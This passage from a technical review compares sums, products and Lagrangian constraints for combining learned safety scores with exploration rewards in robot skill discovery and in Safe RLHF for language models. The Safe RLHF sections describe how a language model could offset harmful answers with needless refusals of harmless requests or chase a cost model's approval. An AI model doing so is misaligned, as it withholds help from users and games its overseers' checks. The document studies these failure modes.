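The Quadruped result supports giving undesirable states a small positive score instead of 0. The score must still be low, since FoG and DoDont both did worse with a minimum of 0.5. A higher minimum can work if violations have lasting effects. In Constraints as Terminations, a soft constraint removes at most 25% of the reward in one step, but the reductions accumulate. Chane-Sane and colleagues start this maximum at 5% and raise it during training, so that the robot can learn to move before the constraints become strict.

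A small positive score keeps the robot learning but still rewards it for entering the hazard. To make entering worse than standing still, a designer can apply the rule from the lunar study to METRA and add 1 to the exploration reward, which then lies between 0 and 2. Entering the hazard then gives a reward of 0.1 · 2 = 0.2, while standing still on safe ground gives 0.9 · 1 = 0.9. The loop through the hazard gives a total of 19, slightly less than the 19.8 for standing still for 22 steps.

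This looks like a purely multiplicative solution, but multiplying out the bracket gives

f · (r + 1) = f · r + f

which is the old product plus a safety bonus with a weight of 1. Adding a constant c instead of 1 would give the bonus a weight of c. Subtracting a penalty k · (1 − f) from the product has the same effect when all episodes have the same length. If the episode or the reward stream can end early, the added constant also rewards survival. Chane-Sane and colleagues cite an earlier result that a large enough constant makes an agent respect its constraints when any violation ends the reward stream, although this strict form of termination is the one that failed on their robot.

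The table shows how large the penalty k must be for standing still to yield more reward than the unwanted behaviour in the running example. The last column gives the weight w that plain addition, r + w · f, would need.

| Unwanted behaviour | Product alone | Product with penalty | Plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a large hazard area | always pays more | k above 0.125 | w above 1.25 |
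| Crossing the ten-step strip with 50 steps left | always pays more | k above 4.6 | w above 6.25 |
| Looping through the hazard | always pays more | k above 0.91 | any positive w |

Multiplication removes most of the reward for entering a large hazard area, so the penalty needs only a tenth of the weight it needs under plain addition to keep the robot out. The advantage is much smaller for the strip, because most of the reward comes from the safe ground behind it. Plain addition works better for the loop because it leaves the METRA penalty for walking back at full size.

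Another option is to penalise standing still. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained one version of their robot with a reward for following a commanded speed, and another in which failing to follow it counted as a violation. On the real robot, the first version often did not try to climb stairs sideways and succeeded in 42.5% of trials. The second succeeded in 85%, but it exceeded its torque limit 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the first. They suggest the second version was more likely to try unsafe movements to complete the task.

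Adding a penalty also gives up the main advantage of multiplication. Every threshold for k in the table grows in proportion to the exploration reward, so the designer again has to choose a weight without knowing how large that reward will become.

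## Letting a constraint set the weight

In the constrained combination, the designer sets a limit on cost instead of choosing a weight, and the training program searches for the weight. The limit means the same thing even when the exploration reward grows. But the agent can break the limit during the search, and the limit usually applies only to the average cost.

### From a limit to a moving weight

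The standard method folds the limit into the objective, which then becomes the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

J(π) is the policy's average return, J_C(π) its average total cost and d the limit. The weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. The agent searches for the policy that maximizes L, while the program searches for the λ that minimizes it. If the policy exceeds the limit, J_C(π) − d is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy stays below the limit, J_C(π) − d is negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). The agent therefore does best with the policy that has the highest return within the limit.

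In practice the two searches alternate. The agent trains for a while with λ fixed, the program measures the cost, and then it updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d))

While λ is fixed, the term λ · d is a constant, so the agent maximises the total of r − λ · c, where c is the cost of a step. If c is 1 − f, where f is the safety score, then r − λ · c equals r + λ · f − λ. At any given moment, the agent therefore has the same incentives as under the additive combination with weight λ, except that the constant −λ matters if episodes can end early.

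Suppose the robot stands at the edge of a large hazard area, its assigned direction points straight into the hazard, and the episode has 100 steps. Each step in the hazard gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Standing still on safe ground gives 0 for both. The cost limit is 25, η is 0.012, and the robot adapts fully to each new λ. It enters whenever 1 − λ is positive.

| Round | λ | Net reward per hazard step | Hazard steps | Next λ |
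|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 + 0.012 · 75 = 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 + 0.012 · 75 = 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.8 − 0.012 · 25 = 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.8 |

The first update leaves a small incentive to enter, the second removes it, and the third lowers λ again because the robot is now 25 steps under the limit. If the exploration reward tripled, λ would have to exceed 3 instead of 1. That would take four updates instead of two, and the designer would not have to change anything.

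### Overshoot and delay

The multiplier in the table never settles. From round 2 on, the robot enters the hazard only in every fourth round. Its cost averages exactly 25 but is never close to 25 in any one round. A smaller step size reduces the swings in λ but prolongs the first violation. With η = 0.0012, the robot enters the hazard in each of the first 12 rounds.

Real agents also need time to adapt to a new λ. If the robot keeps entering for two more rounds after λ has passed 1, λ climbs to 3.6, and the robot then stands still for nine rounds while λ comes back down. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show such a delay in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the multiplier kept growing for about 8,000 training rounds after it crossed the threshold before the policy switched.

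One remedy is to make λ react to more than the accumulated excess. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use this version in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. It comes from the PID Lagrangian method that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the accumulated excess, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round, or 0 if the cost fell. The ordinary update uses only I. The Δ term responds to a violation immediately and disappears when the violation ends, so there is less accumulated excess to reduce afterward. However, the designer must now choose three coefficients, and Gao and colleagues note that multiplier methods are sensitive to their initial parameters.

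### Problems that no fixed weight solves

A better step size would not fully solve the robot's problem. The best policy within the limit spends 25 steps in the hazard, for instance by waiting 75 steps and entering for the last 25. But with a fixed λ, k steps in the hazard yield a total of k · (1 − λ), so the best k is 100 if λ is below 1 and 0 if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every k yields the same total, so 25 is no better than any other value.

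Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same thing with a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must pass through the base to get from one region to the other. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Under a weighted reward, a step at the base earns 1, and a step in a region earns that region's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one region's multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same.

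They also prove that alternating can still work. If the agent always uses a best policy for the current multipliers and the updates never stop, its long-run averages meet every requirement and its reward comes close to the optimum. The proof assumes that some policy meets all requirements by some margin. The guarantee doesn't hold if a designer stops training and keeps the last policy, which may always enter the hazard.

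They solve this by adding the multipliers to the state. During training, the policy receives many values of λ as input and learns the best behaviour for each, much as α-HaSD learns one policy for several weights. After training, the update rule keeps running and changes λ while the agent acts. In one test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

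This works well for monitoring, where only the long-run share of time matters. But the robot at the hazard would deliberately alternate between reckless and overcautious behaviour.

### Limits that hold only on average

A robot that spends 100 steps in the hazard in one episode and none in the next three meets an average limit of 25 steps per episode. That may be acceptable if each step in the hazard wears the joints, but not if it endangers a person.

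To obey a limit in every episode, the agent has to know how much of it is left. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) therefore adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises the reward when the agent violates the constraint. A robot that knows it has used 12 of its 25 steps can turn around and reach safe ground in time. The method can also limit the probability of exceeding a threshold, or the average cost of the worst episodes.

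A stricter version, by Sootla and colleagues (2022), sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeds the limit, so that practically every episode should stay within it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead, because its proofs require the agent's expected returns to stay finite.

### One constraint for every skill

Skill discovery adds another average, this one over skills. If all skills share one multiplier, three skills that never enter the hazard can offset a fourth that spends the whole episode there.

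URSA, the method in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, avoids this by limiting the cost of every skill separately. Its multipliers are outputs of neural networks that receive the current state and the skill, so the weight on safety can be high for a risky skill and low for a harmless one. URSA also has a second constraint, which requires the robot to perform the skill it was assigned. The policy maximises

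(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) · V − λ₁(1 − λ₂) · (D − δ) − λ₂ · C

V is the expected return from a task reward, mainly for walking forward. D measures how far the behaviour is from the assigned skill, δ is the permitted distance, and C is the expected total cost. Both multipliers stay between 0 and 1. If λ₁ is 0 and λ₂ is 0.5, return and cost count equally. Raising λ₂ to 0.9 makes the cost count nine times as much as the return. If λ₂ is 1, the return and the skill have no influence, so the robot learns only to be safe. An ordinary multiplier can also make the cost dominate, but only by making the whole training signal very large.

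In the main experiments, a state is safe if the robot's uprightness exceeds 0.7, and the cost is 0.7 minus the uprightness. Safe states therefore have negative costs, which can again offset the positive costs of unsafe states within the same skill. If uprightness runs from 0 to 1, seven steps at 1 offset three steps at 0. In a second set of experiments, where the robot learns to follow commanded speeds, the cost is 0 in every safe state and positive otherwise, so with a limit of zero, good posture at one moment can't offset a fall at another.

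URSA trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, on five hours of real movement. It stored features of the robot's behaviour only from safe states and sampled new skills near them. In simulation, its skills covered four times as many combinations of joint angles as two comparison methods. When the researchers disabled joints or legs, URSA did better than every comparison method in 5 of 9 simulated cases and 3 of 5 real ones. The real-world results come from only two runs. The experiments show that a robot can learn varied skills under such a safety constraint. They don't show how much the constraint protected the robot, because none of them isolates its effect or reports how often the robot fell.

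### A separate critic for each reward

Kim, Kwon and colleagues introduced safety-aware skill discovery as a research problem in 2023, with a method called SASD. SASD has the robot perform several skills in a row in each episode, so that it also learns to switch between them safely. In *SLIM*, Emukpere, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare SASD with their own method on a simulated robot arm that learns to move a cube on a table.

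SLIM uses three rewards: the exploration reward of LSD, a reward for bringing the gripper close to the cube, and a safety reward of −1 for states that break a rule, such as the arm colliding with itself. It trains a separate critic (a network that predicts total future reward) for each one, whereas an agent usually has a single critic. Each critic yields an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action. SLIM rescales the three sets of advantages to a common size and adds them with equal weights.

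SLIM changes the weight on safety as the spread of the advantages changes. If the exploration advantages typically vary by 10 and the safety advantages by 0.5, rescaling gives safety 20 times the weight it would have in a plain sum. If the exploration advantages shrink to 1, the factor falls to 2. This solves the problem of a changing exploration reward, but SLIM sets no limit on cost, so the designer can't specify how much danger is acceptable.

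With LSD alone, the arm often knocked the cube off the table. SASD learned to push the cube safely but not to pick it up. SLIM learned to grasp and lift the cube, and moved it to more places than SASD did while being about as safe. Much of this advantage may come from the reward for approaching the cube, since SLIM without that reward behaved much like SASD.

The comparison with summed rewards is fairer because it uses the same three rewards. With a plain sum and one critic, the arm learned some grasping but fewer kinds of movement. It did worse when the rewards were rescaled before being added, mostly failing to pick up the cube, so the difference in scale can't be the whole problem. Emukpere and colleagues suspect that the rewards interfere with each other when one critic learns their sum, but they leave the cause for further study.

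### Protecting the task reward from exploration

A constraint can also keep exploration from displacing the task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) do this in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* with a method called EIPO. The agent maximises the sum of task and intrinsic reward, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. With a multiplier α, the reward for a step becomes

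(1 + α) · r_task + r_intrinsic

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares its return with the exploring policy's. If the exploring policy earns 80 and the task-only policy earns 100, α rises by 0.1 with a step size of 0.005. If the exploring policy earns more than the task-only policy, α falls and novelty gets more weight.

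Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with the prediction-error bonus of Burda and colleagues. Adding this bonus with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of beating training on the task reward alone, while EIPO had a 0.65 probability. EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating training with a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, so the agent moved from exploring to collecting points, but in some it fell, which a shrinking schedule would not have allowed. The gains were less consistent with a different intrinsic reward. They suggest that the step size or starting value of α may need tuning for each bonus.

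The EIPO paper also suggests using the method for other auxiliary rewards. If the protected reward were a learned safety score, the agent could explore only among policies with the highest possible total score. Since a learned score is rarely the same everywhere, the agent might then have to stay at the spot with the highest score. To avoid this, a designer would need to allow some loss of safety score, much as SMERL's threshold allows some loss of task return.

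### When the agent underestimates the cost

Even with a high enough multiplier, an agent can enter a hazard if its critic underestimates the cost there. Gao and colleagues argue that this underestimation is systematic. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic independently estimates each at 8 or 12 with equal probability. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate acts on an 8 three times out of four and a 12 otherwise. These average 9, which is below the true cost even though the critic's estimates for each action are right on average. The researchers compared predictions with the average cost of 1,000 episodes and found clear underestimates in two standard methods, one with a multiplier and one without.

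Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states from the most recent training data and adds an intrinsic cost to states that resemble them:

c_intrinsic = √(sum of K over the 10 nearest stored states), with K = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

The intrinsic cost penalizes the agent for returning to a familiar danger, the reverse of a novelty bonus. Before rescaling, it is 3.16 if all ten stored states are identical to the current one, 0.95 if they are 0.1 away and 0.10 if they are 1 away. MICE adds it to the real cost with a weight that rises when the critic has underestimated the cost and falls when it has overestimated it. The weight also decays during training. The limit applies to the sum of both costs, so the real cost must stay below the limit by at least the intrinsic cost.

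In four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, MICE broke the cost limit less than the methods it builds on and earned similar rewards. In the running tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The memory appears to matter, because replacing it with a constant added to every cost estimate lowered rewards, and a constant of 5 caused more violations than 3. But the memory can only hold dangers the agent has already met. Gao and colleagues suggest filling it from existing data where meeting those dangers would be too harmful, as in driving.

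### Safe RLHF: limiting the harm in a language model's answers

Designers also use multipliers to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model trains to earn a high reward. People want answers that are both helpful and harmless, but the two goals can conflict, since a refusal is harmless and often unhelpful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harmfulness.

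Annotators first marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula. The cost model can't rely on rankings alone, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies, and a limit needs a zero. Its loss therefore has a second part, which uses the safe and unsafe labels. For each answer it adds

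−log σ(s · C), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where C is the predicted cost and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. A harmful answer with a predicted cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one with −2 adds 2.13. After training, a positive cost means "harmful" and a negative one "harmless".

The multiplier starts at 0.5 or 1 and follows a rule that keeps it positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

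With the third round's step size of α = 0.04, an average cost 5 above the limit raises λ from 1 to 1.22. If λ has fallen to 0.1 after a long safe period, the same violation raises it only to 0.102. The rule therefore reacts slowly when a model that has been safe becomes harmful again.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model more helpful. Each round also brought new human feedback, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so these gains are not due to the multiplier alone.

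A more direct test compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. The test included no weight between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better-chosen fixed weight might have closed some of the gap. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that process images as well as text.

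### Harmful answers offset by harmless ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the later ones. But nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15 average −3. So the model can offset a seriously harmful answer with extremely cautious ones, perhaps by refusing harmless requests.

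The 2024 method Rectified Policy Optimization addresses this objection. It replaces negative costs with 0, so harmless answers no longer offset harmful ones. In the example, the average rises from −3 to 1.5, which violates a limit of 0. However, the stricter limit depends more on the cost model's accuracy. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified about 86% of answers correctly. If the cost model gives some harmless answers a positive cost, even a harmless language model exceeds a rectified limit of 0. The multiplier then keeps rising, and the language model has a growing incentive to give only answers that the cost model rates as safe, whether or not they are useful.

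*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several newer alternatives. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. This helps when a measured average might look safe by chance, but if the guarantee covers only the average, extra caution on some prompts can still offset harm on others. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. In the strictest form of such a constraint, the share of answers above any given cost may be no larger than in a reference distribution, which prevents this offsetting. SafeDPO (2025) keeps the safety constraint but replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

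These three methods change the language model, whereas LARA, the 2026 paper's own method, leaves it unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which avoids the multiplier's swings but has to be large enough from the start.

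## Experiments that compare addition with multiplication

According to their formulas, sums, products and constraints should behave differently, but few experiments have tested this while keeping the learned safety term the same. The papers on DoDont and COLLIE each compare a sum with a product. Both sets of results favour the product, but neither shows that a well-tuned sum would do worse.

### DoDont: several weights on one task

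Kim and colleagues used the task with a hazardous left side and trained Cheetah, which can only move left or right. They combined the METRA reward with the classifier's score p(s, s′) in two ways:

r_METRA + α · p(s, s′)

r_METRA · α · p(s, s′)

The sum did not match the product at any of the several values of α tested. As in the other experiments, the comparison used four random seeds and safe state coverage as the measure of the skills.

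Their explanation is that the product directly controls how much the METRA reward counts, while the sum does so only indirectly. They concede that a sum might do as well, but expect it would need careful tuning. The experiment therefore shows that a good weight is hard to find, but does not rule one out.

The running example suggests that some weight should let the sum match the product. Suppose Cheetah stands at the boundary with a skill that points left, and the scores are again 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left. A sum with a weight of 2 keeps the robot out, while the product still gives a small reward for entering. For skills that point right, both forms reward travel. A sum with a weight of 2 should therefore do at least as well as the product, provided that the exploration reward stays at 1 and the score is uniform on each side. Neither condition is likely to hold during training,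 because φ is still being trained and a learned score varies from place to place. The weights that Kim and colleagues tried may have missed the useful range, or the range may have moved as the exploration reward changed.

Multiplication's success on this task is also less certain than a single experiment suggests. Yang and colleagues ran DoDont on Cheetah with the hazard on the right instead, and it did poorly. They found that the classifier was unsure about the starting states, which harmed exploration. But on Quadruped, DoDont learned to avoid the hazard. The quality of the score may therefore matter as much on this task as whether it is added or multiplied.

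Kim and colleagues also describe the agent's input inconsistently. According to the main text, the comparison followed the earlier hazard experiment, in which the agent saw camera images, but according to the appendix, the agent received the robot's numerical state. With images, φ has to estimate the robot's position from the colour of the floor, which could slow the growth of the exploration reward and make a fixed weight harder to choose.

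The task also suits multiplication because it has no narrow hazard with safe ground behind it, and no small safe area where a robot could gain reward by looping through the hazard.

### COLLIE: a weight of 1 on two tasks

Luan and colleagues replaced COLLIE's product with the sum

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z + w(s)

in which the safety term w(s) has a fixed weight of 1. They trained five agents of each kind. The table gives the average safe state coverage and the standard deviation between runs, with plain METRA for comparison.

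| Method | Ant North | Ant Hole |
|---|---|---|
| METRA, no safety term | −1,426 ± 756 | 1,179 ± 147 |
| Sum | 1,161 ± 158 | 354 ± 178 |
| Product | 1,333 ± 129 | 1,149 ± 127 |

In Ant North, where one large area is safe and the rest is hazardous, the sum achieved 94% of the product's improvement over METRA. The remaining gap of 172 is about 1.9 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it could be due to chance. A weight of 1 happens to be reasonable here because safe ground counts as neutral in this task, which makes w close to 1 there and close to 0 deep in the hazard. Standing still on safe ground therefore gives a reward of about 1, and a step into the hazard gives at most about 1.

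In Ant Hole, the gap of 795 is about eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The incentives don't explain the gap either. Suppose that w is exactly 1 on safe ground and 0 in a hole, that a straight path crosses the hole in k steps, and that walking around it takes m extra steps. With the sum, the robot loses k of the safety term by crossing and m of the exploration reward by walking around. With the product, it loses the same amounts, but both come from the reward. Under both forms, it should walk around whenever m is smaller than k.

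METRA entered roughly 600 hazardous places but reached about 1,780 safe ones. Unless the agent with the sum entered more hazardous places than METRA, it reached fewer than about 960 safe ones. The sum must therefore have reduced exploration, and the low score is not mainly due to more visits to hazardous places. The exploration reward may have been well below 1 for part of training, so that small differences in w outweighed it and the robot stayed near the best-rated spots. Luan and colleagues do not report the share of safe places for the sum, which would help to test this.

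They conclude that the product better preserves the theory behind COLLIE. However, deriving the product from that theory requires an approximation. They also tested only one weight. If the exploration reward really was too small compared with w, a weight of 0.2 might have closed much of the gap.

### Comparisons that also change the exploration reward

Kim and colleagues also compared DoDont with SMERL and DGPO, which add rewards instead of multiplying them. Both methods used DoDont's classifier score p as the task reward. SMERL's diversity reward was q(z|s), the probability that a network q assigns to the robot's skill given its state. DGPO's total reward was

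r_DGPO = p(s, s′) + α · min over z′ ≠ z of log( q(z|s′) / (q(z|s′) + q(z′|s′)) )

In the hazard task, both methods produced robots that stayed almost still on the safe side, while DoDont explored widely.

This result may not be due to addition, because SMERL and DGPO also replace METRA's reward for distance with a reward for recognisable skills, which a robot can earn almost without moving. Multiplication would not change this for SMERL, because p · q(z|s) is also high for a recognisable pose on safe ground. Kim and colleagues attribute the lack of movement to the diversity reward.

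Separating the effect of the intrinsic reward from the effect of how it is combined with the safety score requires four agents: METRA with a sum, METRA with a product, and the same two combinations for the reward based on q. Kim and colleagues tested METRA with both, but tested the reward based on q only with sums. DGPO's reward would also need rescaling before multiplication because it is never positive. Without rescaling, a low safety score would reduce the penalty for indistinct skills in the places the robot should avoid.

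Other papers leave similar gaps. Hussonnois and colleagues show with HaSD that a sum can reduce hazard contact and preserve most of the exploration, but they did not test a product. Yang and colleagues tested the product and, in effect, the two extremes of the sum. Plain METRA gives the safety term a weight of 0, and an agent rewarded only with CLIP's score corresponds to a very large weight. Yang and colleagues report no tests of the weights in between, where any useful ones would lie.

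### Sums and products of hand-written terms

Engineers face the same choice when they write every part of a reward by hand. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, trained controllers for a small racing drone. An earlier system, Neuroflight, added five reward terms whose coefficients ranged from 1 to a billion. Mysore and colleagues replaced them with three terms between 0 and 1, for accurate turning, smooth motor signals and suitable thrust, and combined them by their geometric mean:

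r = (r₁ · r₂ · … · r_K)^(1/K)

When the terms are added, an agent can neglect one objective if it does well on the rest. For example, an agent that scores 1, 1 and 0 averages 0.67 and beats an agent that scores 0.6 on all three. Under a geometric mean, the first agent scores close to 0, so the balanced agent does better. A small constant added to each term prevents a single zero from making the whole product zero.

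Every controller trained this way could fly the real drone, whereas Neuroflight had produced one usable controller out of dozens. The motors drew 5.86 amps on average, compared with 22.87 for the Neuroflight controller. But Mysore and colleagues also changed the information the controller received and the flight commands it practised on, so the drone results don't show how much of the difference was due to multiplication.

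They therefore ran a separate test on four simulated tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant, Acrobot and Pendulum) with three common learning algorithms (DDPG, PPO and SAC). They trained agents on either a sum or a product of the reward terms and evaluated each agent by both measures, which gives 24 comparisons. The agents trained on products varied less between runs in 19 of the 24, and in 13 of those their variance was less than half that of the agents trained on sums.

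Average performance was less one-sided. Agents trained on the product did better in 6 of 12 cases when judged by the sum, and in 9 of 12 when judged by the product. In HalfCheetah, agents trained on the sum with DDPG and PPO travelled further but used more energy and pushed more joints to their limits, which is the kind of trade-off that multiplication discourages.

Low variance can also mean that agents consistently failed to learn, as SAC did on Ant when trained with the product. It scored −138 ± 39 by the summed measure, compared with 1,300 ± 226 when trained with the sum. SAC also failed when Mysore and colleagues rewarded it only for normalised progress, so rescaling the progress term probably caused the failure.

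Rescaling affects most of the other comparisons too. The products used terms normalised to between 0 and 1, while the sums for HalfCheetah, Ant and Pendulum used the tasks' existing hand-tuned weights. Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm upright, was the only task in which both forms used identical terms, although the sum gave them equal, untuned weights. The product raised Acrobot's average summed reward by 40% with DDPG, 11% with PPO and 44% with SAC, but it reduced the variation between runs in only three of six comparisons. The results from this best-controlled task therefore support the claim of higher rewards but not the claim of greater consistency, which the study emphasises.

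These results only partly apply to learned safety terms. The geometric mean requires terms that are never negative, but METRA's reward is negative whenever the robot moves against its assigned direction. Taking the root also reduces the safety score's effect on the combined reward. If the exploration reward is 1, raising the safety score from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the combined reward by 9 under a plain product but by 3 under the geometric mean.

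### Merging several exploration rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger comparison, with more than 4,000 experiments but no safety term. Their framework, HIRE, merges up to four intrinsic rewards by taking their sum, product or maximum, or by cycling through them one per step, and adds the result to the task reward. They tested all 11 combinations of two or more intrinsic rewards with each merging method on eight MiniGrid grid worlds and eight Procgen video games with program-generated levels, using five seeds per environment.

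The table shows how often each strategy produced the best result in an environment and its share of the 20 best results per environment. The rest of these results came from single intrinsic rewards or the task reward alone.

| Strategy | Best in MiniGrid | Best in Procgen | Top 20, MiniGrid | Top 20, Procgen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Product | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 16.3% | 21.9% |
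| Maximum | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| Sum | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 21.9% | 18.1% |

The cycle was clearly the most robust strategy. Whether the sum or the product did better depended on the benchmark. The product did relatively poorly in MiniGrid, especially where the agent had to open doors or pass through rooms in sequence, but it did very well in two Procgen games. Yuan and colleagues note that a product shrinks toward zero when any one of its rewards is near zero.

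Their set-up may have made this worse. They chose one exploration coefficient per benchmark and used it for every strategy, although a product of small rewards is much smaller than their sum. Two bonuses of 0.1 add up to 0.2 but multiply to 0.01, so the product would have one-twentieth of the sum's influence next to the task reward.

The ranking also shouldn't guide the choice between addition and multiplication for a safety term. A novelty bonus falls towards zero as places become familiar, so a product of bonuses can vanish almost everywhere. But a safety score can stay high in safe places however often the agent visits them.

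The cycle would work badly for safety. If exploration and safety counted on alternate steps, a robot at the edge of a large hazard would earn an average of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 per step by entering and (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 by standing still. It would therefore enter, as it would with a sum with a weight of 1, which gives exactly twice these rewards. It could also time a brief visit to the hazard for a step on which only exploration counts. With the maximum, a full step in the assigned direction earns a reward of 1 both inside and outside the hazard, because the exploration reward exceeds both safety scores, so the safety term doesn't affect where the robot walks.

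*Self-Harmony* (2025) presents a method for training language models on maths problems and includes a small experiment that handles differences in scale more carefully. The experiment compares a product of reward components with a sum whose weights match each component's proportional influence in the product. It normalises both rewards to 1 and keeps all other training settings identical. The two versions ended with similar accuracy, and the model trained with the product learned slightly faster at the start. This fits the view that much of a product's advantage over a sum comes from scale. But the task has no hazards, so it can't show how the two forms differ when an agent moves through safe and dangerous places.

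### The missing three-way test

No published study seems to compare a tuned sum, a product and a self-adjusting constraint using the same learned safety term on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues and Luan and colleagues compared sums with products. For language models, the Safe RLHF study compared fixed weights with a multiplier that changes during training. No study compares products with constraints. The 2026 papers on skill discovery do not make the three-way comparison either. COLLIE's main comparisons include no self-adjusting constraint, and SRSD, the method of Hussonnois and colleagues that learns from category labels, only adds its rewards.

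Such a test should use one frozen score for all three forms, so that differences in labelling can't affect the result. It must also vary the setting that controls caution in each form: the weight for the sum, the minimum score of a hazardous state for the product, and the cost limit for the constraint. Plotting safe places visited against hazardous places visited, for several values of each setting, would show whether one form explores more at the same level of danger. A single value of safe state coverage can't show this, as the result for the sum in Ant Hole illustrates.

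The results should also depend on the layout. A large hazard area should favour the product, while a narrow hazard with safe ground behind it should favour a strict constraint or a sum with a large weight. A small safe area surrounded by hazard would test whether agents trained on a product learn to collect reward by looping.

Tuning can also make the comparison unfair. If a researcher tries five weights for the sum and keeps the best, that weight may have done well partly by luck, so the final comparison needs new random seeds. It also needs more runs than is usual in this field. If results vary between runs by about 130, as COLLIE's did in Ant North, each method needs about 14 runs for a difference of 100 between them to be twice its standard error.

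## What happens when the learned safety term is wrong

Exploration makes errors in a learned safety score more likely because it takes the agent to states unlike those in the training data. The harm from an error depends partly on how the score enters the reward.

### How an error changes the reward

If a state's safety score is too high by e, the additive combination makes the agent's reward too high by w · e, regardless of the exploration reward r. The multiplicative combination makes it too high by e · r, so the error grows with the exploration reward. A novelty bonus is largest in the states the agent has visited least, and these are usually also the states with the fewest examples for training the safety term.

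Suppose the agent has never visited a hazardous state that should score 0.1 but has a learned score of 0.6. It could instead return to a safe state that scores 0.9 and that it has visited 100 times. The bonus for the nth visit is 1/√n, and the additive weight is 2.

| Combination | Familiar safe state | New hazard, correct score | New hazard, wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 |
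| Product | 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 | 0.6 · 1 = 0.6 |

The error adds 1 to the sum on both the first and the hundredth visit, while the amount it adds to the product falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Even so, an agent that compares only these immediate rewards enters the hazard far more often under the product. The error raises the number of worthwhile visits from 0 to 2 under the sum, and from 1 to 44 under the product.

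The sum still gives the safe state 0.6 more reward for safety, which soon outweighs the shrinking bonus. Under the product, only the ratio between the safety scores matters, and the error raised the hazard's score from a ninth of the safe state's to two thirds. An equally large error in the safe state, lowering its score from 0.9 to 0.4, would cut the reward there by only a little more than half. The product is therefore most vulnerable to high scores in places that should score near zero.

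The METRA reward doesn't fade with repeated visits, so when it is multiplied by the safety score, the same error can raise the reward by as much as 0.5 at every step for as long as the score stays wrong. But the robot gets this extra reward only while it keeps moving in its assigned direction. When the two terms are added instead, it can get the extra 1 per step by standing still, so it may stay at a single overrated spot.

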